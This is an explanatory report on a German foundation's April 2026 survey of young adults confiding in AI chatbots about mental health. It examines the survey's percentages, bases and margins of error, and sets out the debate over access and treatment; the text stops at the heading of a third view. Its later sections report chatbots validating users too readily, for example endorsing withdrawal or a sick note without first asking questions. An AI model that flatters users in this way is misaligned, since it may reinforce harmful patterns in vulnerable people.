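# The April 2026 German survey on young people, AI chatbots and mental health

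## The survey, the foundation behind it and the terms needed to read it

On 28 April 2026 the German Depression Aid and Suicide Prevention Foundation published a survey of 2,500 people aged 16 to 39, so its "young adults" include school pupils and people close to forty. Of those surveyed, 65% reported having talked to one of the large AI chatbots about their own psychological problems as they would to a trusted friend or a therapist.

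Ten of the 24 year-groups in the survey are in their thirties, although the headline on the German news agency dpa's English report in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, refers simply to the "young": *Medics concerned as young reach out to AI for mental health advice* (2026). The survey gives figures for two populations, all people aged 16 to 39 and those among them with depression. Most of the press release, Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe's *Jeder dritte jüngere Mensch mit Depression nutzt KI als Psycho-Coach* (2026) ("One in three younger people with depression uses AI as a psycho-coach"), concerns the second group, and the 65% appears near the end. The interviews took place online in March 2026, according to DocCheck, a German website for health professionals.

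### The Foundation

The organisation's German name is Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe und Suizidprävention (hereafter "the Foundation"). It was founded in 2008, according to its fundraising page *Hilfe für an Depression Erkrankte und Angehörige*, and is based in Leipzig. Its stated purpose is to improve the situation of people with depression in Germany through research, better care, public information and professional training, and so prevent suicides and suicide attempts.

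The Foundation's chairman is the psychiatrist Ulrich Hegerl, who also heads its research centre. The centre has been academically based at the psychiatric clinic of Frankfurt University Hospital since 2019, and Hegerl has held a research professorship at Goethe University there since January 2025. The Foundation's annual activity report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024*, lists a council of 14 members, half of whom have the title of professor. The people who run the Foundation therefore know the illness well, but they are not neutral about who should treat it, because they come largely from the professions whose work a chatbot might supplement or displace.

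The Foundation offers patients and relatives a free telephone information line (0800 33 44 533), an email advice service and the online self-help programme iFightDepression. Its patient leaflet also lists moderated online forums, including one for young people aged 14 and over, and local "alliances against depression" in more than 90 towns and regions. Public information is a large part of the Foundation's work. In 2024 it issued 19 press releases and counted more than 1,280 press and online articles that mentioned it or Hegerl.

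One regular source of that coverage is the Depression Barometer, the Foundation's yearly survey of adults, which began in 2017. The latest edition, carried by the German science news service idw as *Deutschland-Barometer Depression* (2026), came out on 24 November 2026 and surveyed 5,323 people aged 18 to 69. It also includes questions on AI, so it is easy to confuse with the April survey, but the two have different samples and age ranges.

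The Foundation gets most of its money from grants and gifts. For 2024, the Foundation (2025) reported about €1.36 million in grants, donations and additions to its endowment, €415,000 from commercial activities and €188,000 from charitable operations. It ended the year with a surplus of about €145,000. An accounting firm compiled these figures from the Foundation's books but did not audit them. The activity report lists three long-standing donors: Deutsche Bahn Stiftung, the German railway company's charitable foundation, which also pays for the Depression Barometer; Maybelline New York, a L'Oréal cosmetics brand; and the Brigitte Letsch foundation. The European Union, the federal research ministry and the innovation fund of the statutory health system have given grants for individual research projects. The Foundation's release on the April survey names no funder.

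The Foundation describes its work as independent of the pharmaceutical industry, and none of the three long-standing donors is a drug company. That matters for a charity whose advice includes taking antidepressants, but it has less bearing on a survey about chatbots. The more relevant interest is the Foundation's own programme, iFightDepression, which the release recommends alongside approved apps to readers who want digital help. The programme is free, so there is no obvious profit in recommending it, but the Foundation is warning about one kind of software while distributing another. This is a reason to judge the advice separately from the percentages, which it gives no reason to doubt.

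### Depression, its treatment and the way to care

"Psychological problems", the phrase behind the 65%, can cover exam nerves, a break-up, a bad month at work or a severe illness, whereas depression is a diagnosis. betanet, a German information service on health and social law, lists its main symptoms as low mood, loss of interest, joylessness, reduced drive, tiredness and a narrowing of activity. Under ICD-10, the international classification German doctors use to code their diagnoses, a depressive episode requires at least two of three core symptoms (low mood, loss of interest or pleasure, lack of energy) for at least two weeks. There must also be further symptoms, such as poor sleep, feelings of guilt or suicidal thoughts, and their number determines whether the episode is mild, moderate or severe. Ordinary sadness tends to lift when circumstances change. betanet's *Depressionen > Behandlung*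 (2026) stresses that people with depression cannot change their state through willpower.

Depression is harder to diagnose than the list suggests, because it often appears as physical complaints and often occurs together with other mental disorders. A physical illness can also look like depression. Hegerl's example in the release is an overactive thyroid, which a doctor rules out with a laboratory test and which neither a chatbot nor a therapist can rule out through conversation.

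NVL-Programm's *Nationale VersorgungsLeitlinie Unipolare Depression* (2022) sets out what German doctors mean by guideline treatment. This national guideline is sponsored jointly by the German Medical Association, the association of statutory health insurance physicians and the umbrella body of the medical societies. The two main treatments are psychotherapy and antidepressant drugs, and the choice depends on severity. For a mild episode, treatment can begin with low-intensity help such as guided self-help or an internet programme. For a moderate episode, psychotherapy and medication are equal options, and for a severe one the guideline recommends combining them. Either treatment can take several weeks to work. Most patients improve considerably, according to the Foundation's activity report, though a minority do not respond or cannot tolerate the treatment. The plain-language edition, NVL-Programm's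 *Unipolare Depression* (2024), is expressly for adults, so it does not cover the 16- and 17-year-olds in the April survey. A separate guideline covers children and adolescents.

The release directs people with depression to family doctors, psychiatrists and psychological psychotherapists. Patients usually see a family doctor first, and Younesi and Biersack, in an article on the guideline for general practice, call depressive illness a very common reason for a consultation. A family doctor can examine patients, diagnose depression, prescribe an antidepressant and refer them on. A psychiatrist is a physician who specialises in mental illness and can also prescribe drugs. A psychological psychotherapist is a psychologist with a state licence to treat mental disorders with psychotherapy, but cannot prescribe drugs. Patients can book a first consultation with one without a referral, and statutory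 health insurance pays for it. Adolescents can also see psychotherapists who specialise in their age group. After a first consultation, the wait for a course of therapy can still be long.

### Two kinds of software

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is an AI system made to converse on any topic. It runs on a large language model, a program that developers first train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to produce answers that people rate as helpful and that stay within the company's rules. If someone types that they can no longer get out of bed and do not know why, the software uses that message and the earlier conversation to generate a reply piece by piece, the same way it would produce a recipe or explain a tax. The reply is not a diagnosis, and no clinician follows up on the case.

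DocCheck describes typical chatbot replies as mirroring the user's feelings, putting the reported problem in order and proposing sensible solutions, with a patience that an overstretched health service often cannot match. A 34-year-old woman told the polling company Ipsos (2026) that she writes everything into ChatGPT and gets quite helpful answers. A tester for the psychotherapists' association bvvp (2026), who played out a case with ChatGPT, was less satisfied, reporting that it answered each new piece of information with a new and very specific interpretation without first asking detailed questions, whereas psychodynamic therapists offer interpretations very rarely. This is one tester's judgement of a few conversations, but it identifies a real difference in method, because a therapist can wait while a chatbot has to reply to every message.

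According to DocCheck, a text conversation also misses non-verbal signals, mismatches between what people say and how they behave, and patterns that only emerge over several sessions. Some users may see the lack of non-verbal signals as an advantage, since nobody is judging their face or posture.

A purpose-built tool is software designed to treat or support people with a mental disorder, whether or not it uses AI. In *KI-Chatbots*, the communication researcher Döveling (2026) contrasts the informal emotional support that young people get from ChatGPT, Gemini or My AI with specialised chatbots such as Woebot, which use structured therapeutic content. Woebot's maker closed the app in 2025. iFightDepression works without a chatbot. It offers information and everyday exercises modelled on cognitive behavioural therapy, a form of psychotherapy that works on habits of thought and action, and a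 doctor or psychotherapist accompanies the patient as a "guide". The European Alliance Against Depression (EAAD), which licenses the programme to the Foundation, describes it as meant for mild to moderate depression.

The two categories can use similar techniques. For example, the aftercare app iCAN, whose trial the Foundation took part in, uses a chatbot to support patients aged 13 to 25 during the three months after a hospital stay for depression. It is purpose-built because it has a narrow definition of who should use it, when and for what, so it can be tested on the people it is meant for. Being purpose-built does not mean that a tool has been proven to work. In Germany, some purpose-built products have official approval as digital health applications, or DiGA, which doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe.

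### Reading the percentages

A sample is *representative* when its make-up matches that of the population it stands for. In practice, pollsters match only a few characteristics. For a survey in March 2026, for example, Ipsos questioned 500 German speakers aged 18 to 75 and set quotas for age, sex and region. Such quotas guarantee the right share of women or of Bavarians, but the sample could still include too many or too few people who like talking to chatbots.

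This limitation matters most when the respondents come from an *online panel*, a pool of people who have signed up to answer internet surveys. The polling firm bilendi drew the 5,196 adults for the Foundation's *Deutschland-Barometer Depression 2025* (2025) from such a panel. People without internet access can't join one, and those who do join may be more at ease with screens than those who don't. That could push up the result of a question about chatbots, and quotas can't be used to work out by how much.

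The *base* of a percentage is the group it is calculated from. When the Foundation reports that 85% found their conversations helpful, the base is chatbot users with depression, not all 2,500 respondents. A base can be much smaller than the full sample. Of the 5,196 adults in the 2025 Barometer, 1,245 reported a medical diagnosis of depression, 288 of those were in a depressive phase at the time, and 260 of those used social media. The base for a chart about social media during depressive phases is therefore 260 people, one in twenty of the sample.

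*Self-report* means that the figures are based on what respondents say about themselves. In the 2025 Barometer, 24% said they had been diagnosed with depression at some time, and another 19% believed they had had it without a diagnosis. AOK Hessen's *Volkskrankheit Depression* (2026) puts doctor-documented depression at 13.2% of people aged ten and over in the state of Hesse. The two figures don't contradict each other, since they cover different age groups and periods, but the number of "people with depression" clearly depends on how depression is measured. Self-reports also contain mistakes. The Barometer is an internet survey, yet 21 of its respondents did not count as private internet users.

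The *margin of error* is how far a result might be off by chance because the pollsters questioned a sample rather than everyone. For a share *p* among *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A result of 65% among 2,500 people has a margin of about two percentage points. In the Barometer's social media chart, 35% of 260 people said they used social media more during a depressive phase, a result with a margin of almost six points. The formula assumes a random sample of the population, which a panel with quotas is not. It therefore covers only the uncertainty from chance, and not any bias in the panel, which a larger sample from the same panel would not reduce.

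*Acquiescence* is the tendency of some respondents to agree with whatever statement they are shown. The 2025 Barometer appears to contain an example. Sixty per cent of respondents agreed that depression is a purely psychological illness, and 55% agreed that it is also a biological illness of the brain. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents agreed with both statements, although the two contradict each other. Some of these people may have read the wording loosely, and others may have just ticked "agree". The two groups are hard to distinguish in a survey made up of agree-or-disagree statements.

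## What the survey found and how far its numbers can be trusted

The 65% is about 1,625 of the 2,500 respondents. Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe says they had "schon einmal" (at some point) talked to one of the large chatbots about their own psychological problems. This measure would count someone who did so once two years ago the same as someone who does so every night.

The dpa report in The Star contains several results that the Foundation left out of its release. Among users, 75% had talked to a chatbot about their problems within the past 30 days, which works out at roughly 49% of all respondents. About a quarter (26%) had longer conversations or talked to the AI much as they would to a real person. Stress, grief and heartbreak were common topics. Among respondents who said they were in a depressive phase at the time, 76% had confided in a chatbot at some point.

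ChatGPT was far ahead at 77%, followed by Gemini (14%) and Microsoft Copilot (4%). The Foundation does not say which group these percentages refer to. It is probably the respondents who had confided in a chatbot, because they made up less than 77% of the full sample. The three shares add up to 95%, which is consistent with each user naming one main product.

### The 185 people behind most of the figures

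In April the Foundation did not disclose how many people with depression it had surveyed. The numbers appeared in August, in a preprint submitted to the journal *JMIR AI*. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as mental health coaches* (Czaplicki, Rentzmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 537 of the 2,500 respondents (21.5%) said a professional had at some time diagnosed them with depression. Of these, 185 had used a chatbot in connection with their depression in the past 30 days, and 143 of the 185 had also had psychotherapy. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and since Hegerl is one of its four authors, it is the Foundation's own account of its data rather than an outside check.

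Those counts make it possible to put a base and a margin of error beside each of the main percentages.

| Result | Share | Base | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has talked to a chatbot about own psychological problems as to a trusted friend or therapist | 65% | 2,500 (all respondents) | ±2 |
| Talks to AI about the depression | 35% | 537 (diagnosed with depression) | ±4 |
| Does so in longer dialogues, as with a human | 10% | 537 | ±3 |
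| Motive: simply to talk to someone | 56% | 185 (chatbot users with depression) | ±7 |
| Motive: to get the illness under control oneself | 46% | 185 | ±7 |
| Motive: encouragement | 41% | 185 | ±7 |
| Motive: information on treatment | 40% | 185 | ±7 |
| Found the AI understanding | 92% | 185 | ±4 |
| Found the AI respectful | 89% | 185 | ±5 |
| Found the conversations helpful | 85% | 185 | ±5 |
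| Came away strengthened | 75% | 185 | ±6 |
| Felt something like closeness | 65% | 185 | ±7 |
| Believe AI made a visit to a doctor or psychotherapist unnecessary | 62% | 185 | ±7 |
| Found it oppressive to talk to a computer program | 57% | 185 | ±7 |
| Had more thoughts of self-harm or suicide afterwards | 53% | 185 | ±7 |
| Rate the AI as better than or as good as their psychotherapy | 65% | 143 (users who had also had therapy) | ±8 |

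These margins allow only for chance, so they are minimums.

Three unrelated results in the table are 65%: the share of all respondents who had confided in a chatbot, the share of users with depression who felt close to it, and the share of users with therapy experience who rated it at least as highly as their therapy. They are easy to mix up. DocCheck, for instance, reported that 65% "of respondents" felt close to the chatbot, which would be more than 1,600 people instead of about 120.

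The Foundation's term "people with depression" also covers anyone who reports ever having had a diagnosis, so some of them will be well now. In the Foundation's 2025 Barometer, only 23% of the adults with a diagnosis were in a depressive phase when they answered. If the same share held in April, about 124 of the 537 were depressed at the time. The 76% that dpa gives for people in a depressive phase would then be based on roughly that many answers, with a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points.

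The group leaves out people who have depression but no diagnosis, so none of the depression figures include someone who turned to ChatGPT instead of a doctor and was never diagnosed. This gap matters because the Foundation's warning is mostly about such people. The group's size is less of a concern, since its 21.5% share in April is close to the 24% of adults up to 69 who reported a diagnosis in the 2025 Barometer.

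The percentages for motives also need correcting, because they almost certainly cover only those who talk to AI about their depression. The German release attributes them to "the younger patients", but only 35% of that group talk to AI about their depression, so 56% of the whole group can't have done so because they wanted someone to talk to. The four shares add up to 183%, so respondents could choose several answers. Wanting someone to talk to was the most common reason, but many people gave it as one of two or three.

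### What the Foundation has disclosed about its method

The Foundation describes the sample for its online interviews in March as representative of people aged 16 to 39. The release does not include the name of the polling firm, the exact dates, the characteristics the pollsters matched to the population, the wording of the questions or the answer options.

The Foundation usually discloses much more than this. For the 2025 Barometer it published a volume of charts that names the polling firm, gives the field dates (16 to 29 September) and breaks the sample down by age and sex. The volume also prints the question, the answer options and the number of people who answered under each chart. No such volume or separate questionnaire has appeared for the April survey. Producing one would have taken little work and would have resolved several of the difficulties below.

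For its opinion questions, the Barometer offered four choices, from "applies completely" to "does not apply at all", and the headline percentage combined the two kinds of agreement. In 2025, 56% agreed that the causes of depression lie mainly in society, but only 9% chose "applies completely". If the Foundation calculated the April percentages the same way, most of the people counted in a figure such as 53% could have agreed only mildly, by choosing "rather applies".

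Czaplicki and colleagues report in the preprint that 75.3% of users felt empowered and 52.9% reported thoughts of self-harm or suicide, but no whole number of people out of 185 gives either figure. The nearest are 139 people (75.1%) and 98 people (53.0%). Likewise, 185 out of 537 is 34.45%, which rounds to 34%, not the published 35%. The researchers most likely weighted the answers, counting some people a little more and others a little less so that the sample resembled the population. They may also have left out people who answered "don't know". Both practices are normal, and both would make the true margins of error somewhat wider than those in the table.

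The Foundation has also not published results by age. If the respondents were spread evenly across the 24 ages surveyed, about 208 of them were 16 or 17. At the average rate of use, about 15 of these would be among the 185 users with depression. We can therefore learn practically nothing about depressed schoolchildren from the ratings of chatbots.

If the online sample over-represents people who are comfortable with screens, the 65% and 35% figures would tend to be too high. The effect on users' opinions of their conversations is less obvious, because they all already use chatbots.

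### Why an English version says 56% instead of 35%

EAAD's English-language *One in three younger people with depression uses AI* gives the main result as 56% of younger people with depression discussing their condition with ChatGPT or similar systems. This contradicts both its own headline and the 35% in the German release.

EAAD's 56% figure appears to be a genuine result with the wrong description. In their preprint, Czaplicki and colleagues report that 56% of people with diagnosed depression had recently used chatbots for mental health purposes of any kind, while 35% had used them specifically about their depression. A woman with a past diagnosis who asks Gemini how to cope with a break-up would count towards the 56% but not the 35%. In the German text, 56% is the share whose motive was wanting someone to talk to, but that match appears to be a coincidence rather than a copying error.

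The preprint's abstract is also confusing, because it gives the 56% and then says that "35% of those" had used chatbots about their depression. Literally, that is 35% of about 301 people, or 105. But the abstract puts the number of these users at 185, which is about 35% of all 537 people with a diagnosis and 61% of the 301. The German release is therefore right on this point, and the correct share is about one in three. In the Foundation's latest Barometer, which idw carried in November, more than a third of people with depression in an older sample use AI for self-help, which is at least compatible with that share.

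EAAD also writes that people with depression "often" have longer conversations with the AI. The German figures are 10% for long dialogues and 35% for any conversation about the illness, so fewer than three in ten of those who discuss their illness with AI have long dialogues. The EAAD page describes the 57% who found the conversations distressing as a share of "respondents with depression", but the German figure is a share of users with depression. EAAD does not appear to have published a correction. Its 56% can be used only as a figure for recent mental health use in general.

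### How 65% of everyone fits with 10% of people with depression

Two findings in the release seem to conflict. Almost two-thirds of all respondents had confided in a chatbot as they would in a friend or therapist, yet only a tenth of those with depression have long, human-like conversations with one. The 76% among people in a depressive phase suggests that depression does not make people reluctant to confide in AI, despite that low figure.

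Much of the gap arises because the figures cover different periods. The 65% covers a respondent's whole life, while the figures for people with depression cover recent use, which for conversations about the illness means the past 30 days. Over the past 30 days, the share of all respondents falls to about 49%. The nearest equivalent for people with depression is the 56% who had recently used a chatbot for mental health purposes. Compared this way, people with a diagnosis are somewhat more likely than others to take their problems to a chatbot.

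The group narrows from 56% to the 35% who talked about the depression itself, and then to the 10%, or about 54 people, who had long conversations. These people make up 29% of those who talked about their depression, close to the 26% that The Star gives for users in general. People with depression who use chatbots thus seem about as likely as other users to have long conversations with them.

(The German sentence could also mean that 10% of the *users* have such dialogues, which would be only 18 or 19 people. The 26% for users in general makes this reading less likely.)

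The 65% figure still conflicts with another result. By the Foundation's description, all of those respondents had talked to a chatbot as they would to a trusted friend or a therapist, but only 26% of users have longer conversations or talk to it much as they would to a person. If the 26% is a share of everyone who had ever confided in a chatbot, it equals about 17% of all respondents. Timing can't explain a drop from 65% to 17% among the same people, so the wording must account for most of it.

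Many respondents probably took "as with a friend or therapist" to describe what they discussed, not how they discussed it. Someone who had once asked a chatbot about panic attacks could then truthfully say yes, since people might discuss panic attacks with a friend. The 65% figure is therefore good evidence that most people in this age group have at some point brought a personal psychological problem to a chatbot, but weak evidence that most of them treat one as a confidant. For the share who do, a figure closer to 17% is more plausible.

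### The ratings, and the 53% who had thoughts of self-harm or suicide

Users with depression rated the chatbots very highly. The lowest of the five positive results, the 65% who felt something like closeness, is well above half even at the bottom of its margin of error. But majorities also reported negative experiences. One respondent explained in the release that the experience could feel oppressive because the AI had been programmed to show understanding and nobody was there who really understood.

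The most alarming figure is the 53% of users who, according to the German release, had "verstärkt" (increased) thoughts of self-harm or suicide after using the AI. That is about 98 people, or 18% of those with a diagnosis and 4% of the whole sample. With a margin of error of seven points, the share of users could be between 46% and 60%, so it may not be a majority. Even 46% would be a serious finding if the question measured what the release implies.

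It is unclear whether the survey's most quoted warning counts everyone who had thoughts of self-harm or suicide after talking to a chatbot, or only those whose thoughts increased. The German wording says "increased", but in the abstract of their preprint, Czaplicki and colleagues write only that 52.9% "reported thoughts of self-harm or suicide following the conversations". The difference is large because suicidal thoughts are a symptom of depression, so some users will have them after a conversation whether or not it affected them. A man who has had such thoughts every day for months, and has them again after closing ChatGPT, belongs in the 53% under the preprint's wording but not under the German. EAAD's English text also says "increased", so the preprint may simply have dropped the word. But a warning quoted this often shouldn't depend on a word that is missing from the researchers' own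 abstract.

Under either wording, the number is based on people's recollections of their own experience, with no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the conversations caused the thoughts or whether people who already had them were more likely to turn to a chatbot.

In the survey, 85% found the conversations helpful and 53% reported thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These shares add up to 138%, so if both have the same base, as the preprint indicates, at least 38% of users, or about 70 people, must have given both answers. At least seven in ten of those who reported such thoughts therefore also called the conversations helpful. By the same arithmetic, at least 28% of users both came away strengthened and reported such thoughts.

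DocCheck went further and wrote that 53% of participants had both described their conversations as helpful and reported thinking more often of self-harm or suicide. The overlap could be that high only if everyone who reported more such thoughts had also found the AI helpful, and nothing the Foundation has published shows that. The true overlap is between 38% and 53%.

The two answers can both be true. The survey asked about a month of use, during which a person might have had twenty useful conversations and one that ended badly. A single conversation can also be useful, for example by explaining how antidepressants work, and still leave the user feeling worse.

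Acquiescence would raise agreement with both positive and negative statements, which is roughly the pattern here, since a majority agreed with each of the eight opinions in the table, favourable and unfavourable. But the share of users who ticked "agree" every time can't be larger than the lowest result, and the gap between 92% for "understanding" and 53% for thoughts of self-harm or suicide shows that many users did distinguish between the statements.

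The 2025 Barometer gives a rough idea of how many people agree with every statement they are shown. The Foundation showed adults eleven statements about depression. Only 21% agreed with the least popular one, that depression is the same as burnout, so at most 21% of that sample can have agreed with all eleven. If 21% of the April users also agreed with everything, which is a deliberately pessimistic assumption, removing them would lower the 53% for thoughts of self-harm or suicide to about 41% of the remaining users, from (53 − 21) ÷ 79, but the 85% for "helpful" only to 81%. At least 17% of all users would still have reported both a helpful conversation and thoughts of self-harm or suicide while rejecting at least one other statement.

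Acquiescence could therefore inflate the 53% considerably, and would inflate the negative results more than the positive ones, but it is unlikely to have produced the whole pattern. Some people also conceal suicidal thoughts even in an anonymous questionnaire, which would have the opposite effect.

The Foundation calls the 53% particularly worrying because 62% of users with depression believe that AI made a visit to a doctor or psychotherapist unnecessary. It fears that someone will have suicidal thoughts after talking to a chatbot and see no reason to get help. But the two published percentages only show that at least 15% of these users, about 28 people, are in both groups. The number could be as high as 98. If most of those who had such thoughts were still seeing a doctor, the two findings together would be much less worrying than the release suggests. The Foundation has the data to count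 the people in both groups, and that count would be more informative than either percentage alone.

All 185 users said that a professional had diagnosed them, and 143 (77%) had been in psychotherapy. The 62% who thought AI had made a visit unnecessary must therefore have meant a further appointment or a return to treatment, rather than their first contact with a professional. At least 39% of users had been in therapy and also thought AI had made a visit unnecessary. Whether this harmed their care depends on whether they skipped an appointment they needed, and they judged for themselves that it was unnecessary.

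### Comparing the chatbot with a psychotherapist

The German release combines two answers, reporting that 65% of users who had been in psychotherapy rated their experience with the AI as better than therapy or just as good. EAAD reports that 29% rated the AI as better and 16% rated it as worse. Together, the two versions imply that about 36% saw no difference. These three groups add up to only 81%, leaving 19% of these users unaccounted for.

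The preprint gives slightly different numbers, with 28.7% finding the AI better and 17.7% finding their therapy better. About 17%, or some 25 people, are unaccounted for. They may have ticked "don't know" or felt that the two experiences could not be compared. Of those who gave a verdict, 79% rated the AI at least as highly as their therapy. The change from 16% to 17.7% is too big to be rounding, but it amounts to only two or three people and could come from weighting the answers differently.

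The Foundation's 65% figure combines users who preferred the AI with those who saw no difference between it and their therapist. Adding the "no difference" group to those who preferred the therapist gives 54%, so it is equally true that most users found their therapist as good as or better than AI.

A fairer test compares only the people who had a preference. The AI leads by 11 points in the preprint's figures, but with 143 respondents, the margin of error on that lead is also about 11 points. EAAD's figures give a 13-point lead with a similar margin of error. So the survey gives some evidence that more of these users preferred the chatbot, but the lead could be close to zero.

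The choice of respondents also favours the AI. All 143 had talked to a chatbot about their depression in the past month. This excludes former patients whose therapy worked so well that they no longer needed to discuss the illness with anyone, as well as people who tried a chatbot, disliked it and stopped. The survey had no matching group of current therapy patients who had given up AI and were asked what they thought of it. Some respondents may also have compared last week's chatbot conversation with a course of therapy that ended ten years ago, perhaps with a therapist who did not suit them. They compared their own impressions of the benefit, not measurements of whether their depression improved.

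## Three views of what the finding means

Few people in the German debate doubt that many young adults confide in chatbots. Most take one of three positions on what this means. In the *access view*, chatbots offer help to people who often have no other. In the *treatment view*, a general-purpose chatbot must not replace diagnosis and treatment. In the *product view*, the problem is using software designed for other purposes, and the answer is AI that developers build and test for people with mental disorders. Hegerl and DocCheck's commentator were responding to the April survey. Most of the others were writing about confiding in chatbots in general, and several hold parts of more than one view.

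### The access view: help within reach

*Therapy via chatbot?* (Sekulla, 2026), a column in the insurer ERGO's online magazine, describes an acquaintance who called her conversations with ChatGPT the best "therapy" she had ever had. She found it hard to open up to other people, and her sessions with the chatbot didn't end after 45 minutes. Both reasons are about being able to talk and have little to do with the quality of the advice. This fits the April survey, where the most common motive was wanting someone to talk to.

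Alexander Wolber makes the practical case for chatbots in *Der KI-Therapeut*, an October 2026 article for the German humanist news service hpd. A chatbot answers within seconds, while someone who wants a psychotherapist has to find one and may then wait months or even years. Therapy usually takes about 50 minutes a week, and a chatbot is also available during the other 10,000-plus minutes. DocCheck adds that users can break off or change the subject whenever they like, and that a chatbot can ease loneliness and make it easier to start talking about a problem.

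The gap in care is large. According to *Basisdaten Psychische Erkrankungen* (2026), a fact sheet from the German psychiatric association DGPPN, 27.8% of adults in Germany, about 17.8 million people, have a mental illness in any one year. Only 18.9% of them contact a professional in that year, which leaves some 14.4 million who do not. That number overstates how many go without care they need, because many will have mild or passing conditions and some will not want treatment. But the gap is also wide among the severely ill. The psychiatrist Philipp Klein told the association's congress that only about half of them seek professional help, as reported in Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Chatbots haben das Risiko, problematische Strategien bei psychisch Kranken zu verstärken* (2026).

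Some users may prefer software to human help, and not just use it as a stopgap. Woebot's maker appealed to such people by advertising its chatbot to adolescents with the words "no couches, no meds, no childhood stuff". Woebot was built for mental health support, but the pitch would suit ChatGPT equally well.

The argument starts from the premise that many people in distress have nobody qualified to talk to when they need it. A chatbot is available immediately, costs nothing, doesn't lose patience and spares the user the embarrassment of telling a person. If talking to it brings some relief, using it is better than being left alone with the problem. Rausch, a psychotherapist and critic of chatbots who tested ChatGPT for the bvvp, makes this point sharply in *Ein „Therapiegespräch“ mit KI*. Rausch asks whether it matters in practice that "real" therapy may be able to do more, when people cannot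 get it.

This argument depends on comparing chatbots with no help at all, which is not always the right comparison. The German crisis line TelefonSeelsorge is free, anonymous and open day and night, so a user has someone else to turn to at two in the morning, if they know about it and can bring themselves to call. Others might have woken a partner or texted a friend. The argument also depends on the assumption that chatbots bring relief. A chatbot that left people feeling worse would not help them, even if it was free, patient and easy to reach.

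Chatbots may also offer less privacy than they seem to. In *Everyone can speak and communicate, but healing with words is an art*, Dittmer (2026), a psychotherapist in Kiel, lists anonymity among the attractions of AI, along with speed and low cost. Users are anonymous to their neighbours and family doctor, but the company that runs the chatbot may still be able to identify them. DocCheck considers the handling of such sensitive health data unresolved.

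Some clinicians accept a more cautious version, in which chatbots help people while they wait for therapy. DocCheck's commentator thinks language models could be a valuable addition for this purpose and as an easy first step into the care system, provided there are clear quality standards, solid data protection and continuous checks of the content by professionals. Hardly anyone who uses ChatGPT at home does so under those conditions. The commentator is therefore endorsing an arrangement that might exist one day, and is much warier of what the survey's respondents were doing.

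### The treatment view: no substitute for diagnosis and care

Hegerl says in the release from Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe that depression is a serious and often life-threatening illness. It needs a professional diagnosis, sometimes with laboratory tests, and treatment that follows the guideline, and he says AI provides neither. He adds that researchers have hardly studied whether chatbots relieve depression or what unwanted effects they may have. He therefore recommends that people with depression keep going to a doctor or psychotherapist.

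The premise about diagnosis is the strongest of these, because a language model cannot take a blood sample, however much it improves. The premise matters most for people who have never seen a doctor about their symptoms, and the survey's depression figures exclude them. For the users those figures do cover, it matters more whether the chatbot supplements their treatment or replaces it.

The lack of research is a different sort of premise because it is provisional. It shows only that nobody knows enough to recommend chatbots, not that they do harm. Hegerl seems to agree. In EAAD's English version, he calls the positive effects that most users report "promising" and limits his verdict to what AI can do "at present". The German release leaves out "promising", which makes him sound sterner. Both versions mention that the Foundation has made the subject a research priority, but neither discusses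 waiting times, the main fact supporting the opposing view.

Many psychotherapists have objections that better data would not resolve. The Deutscher Psychotherapeutentag, the profession's national assembly, passed a resolution at its 42nd meeting warning against the hasty introduction of AI in health care. The assembly holds that only psychotherapists and other licensed health professionals should treat mental illness, and that AI cannot replace the relationships and empathy on which psychotherapy depends.

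Wolber explains why the relationship might matter so much. He accepts that lay readers find it hard to tell a chatbot's written answer to a specific problem from a therapist's. But he describes therapy as a process that can take years and does not always aim at a solution, since some circumstances can't be solved and a person has to get through them with someone's support. In his view, a chatbot only simulates the empathy this requires. However, 65% of users with depression in the survey felt something like closeness to the AI, which complicates his point. Trials would need to test whether simulated empathy can provide some of the benefits of real empathy, but the therapists tend to assume that it can't.

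Responsibility is easier to establish. Slides from the Psychotherapeutenkammer Berlin, the city's professional chamber, set out the contracts and licensing rules that require therapists working for the statutory health insurers to treat patients themselves, as a rule in direct personal contact, so each patient has a particular person who must answer for mistakes. Wolber asks who would be liable if a chatbot mishandled the case of someone who was a danger to themselves, and whether AI should decide who goes into hospital. These are strong reasons not to call a chatbot's replies treatment, but they do not show that the replies are useless, and the rules bind therapists, not young people who use chatbots.

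The remaining objection is that chatbots agree too readily. If a man with depression writes that he would rather cancel on his friends again, a reply that calls this understandable self-care will feel kind, but it may confirm the withdrawal that keeps him depressed. A therapist would probably ask what happened the last time he stayed at home. Experts in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* call the design of such chatbots "antithetical" to mental health care. DocCheck likewise writes that self-therapy with AI reinforces dysfunctional behaviour by encouraging it instead of questioning it.

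Rausch has the most detailed evidence on this, and it is mixed. She posed as a frustrated teacher who wanted to give up her secure civil-service post and become self-employed. GPT-5.2, the current model at the time, tried hard to keep her from making an impulsive decision, whereas earlier models had reportedly encouraged people in such ideas. But when she wrote that she felt low every time she saw the school building, ChatGPT replied that she now needed distance, described a sick note as legitimate and medically understandable, and urged her to see a doctor soon. Taking distance could be right for someone close to collapse but wrong for someone whose fear grows with every day of avoidance, and ChatGPT gave this advice without first finding out which applied to her.

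In a second test, Rausch asked ChatGPT about her habit of putting off the article she was writing. She gave it a set of instructions recommended online, which told it, among other things, to ask clarifying questions before drawing conclusions and to avoid excessive validation. ChatGPT then fell into a rigid pattern, ending every reply by asking what she wanted to do in real life after the conversation. When she objected, the pattern changed for only one reply. She points out that a therapist can plan the course of a 50-minute session, but a chatbot can't know whether a conversation will last five minutes or fifteen hours. She recognised many of her own techniques in its summaries and small practical steps, but found that it lacked the guided discovery through which patients come to understand their experience for themselves.

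Rausch worries most about chatbots agreeing with users when a second person is involved. If one partner brings a chatbot into a quarrel, it has only that partner's account, sometimes given over many weeks, and its replies will tend to reinforce that side. One of her patients forgot on a date that the woman he was meeting had an allergy, and had AI write a wonderful apology for him. Rausch says he could instead have asked it why his forgetfulness had hurt her, and then apologised properly. The same software could have helped with either, so part of the problem is what people ask it to do.

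This evidence comes from one therapist and a few conversations, and OpenAI has changed its models since. Still, ChatGPT contradicted her on a major decision, so "chatbots just agree" is too simple a description of the weakness.

### The product view: build and test AI for the purpose

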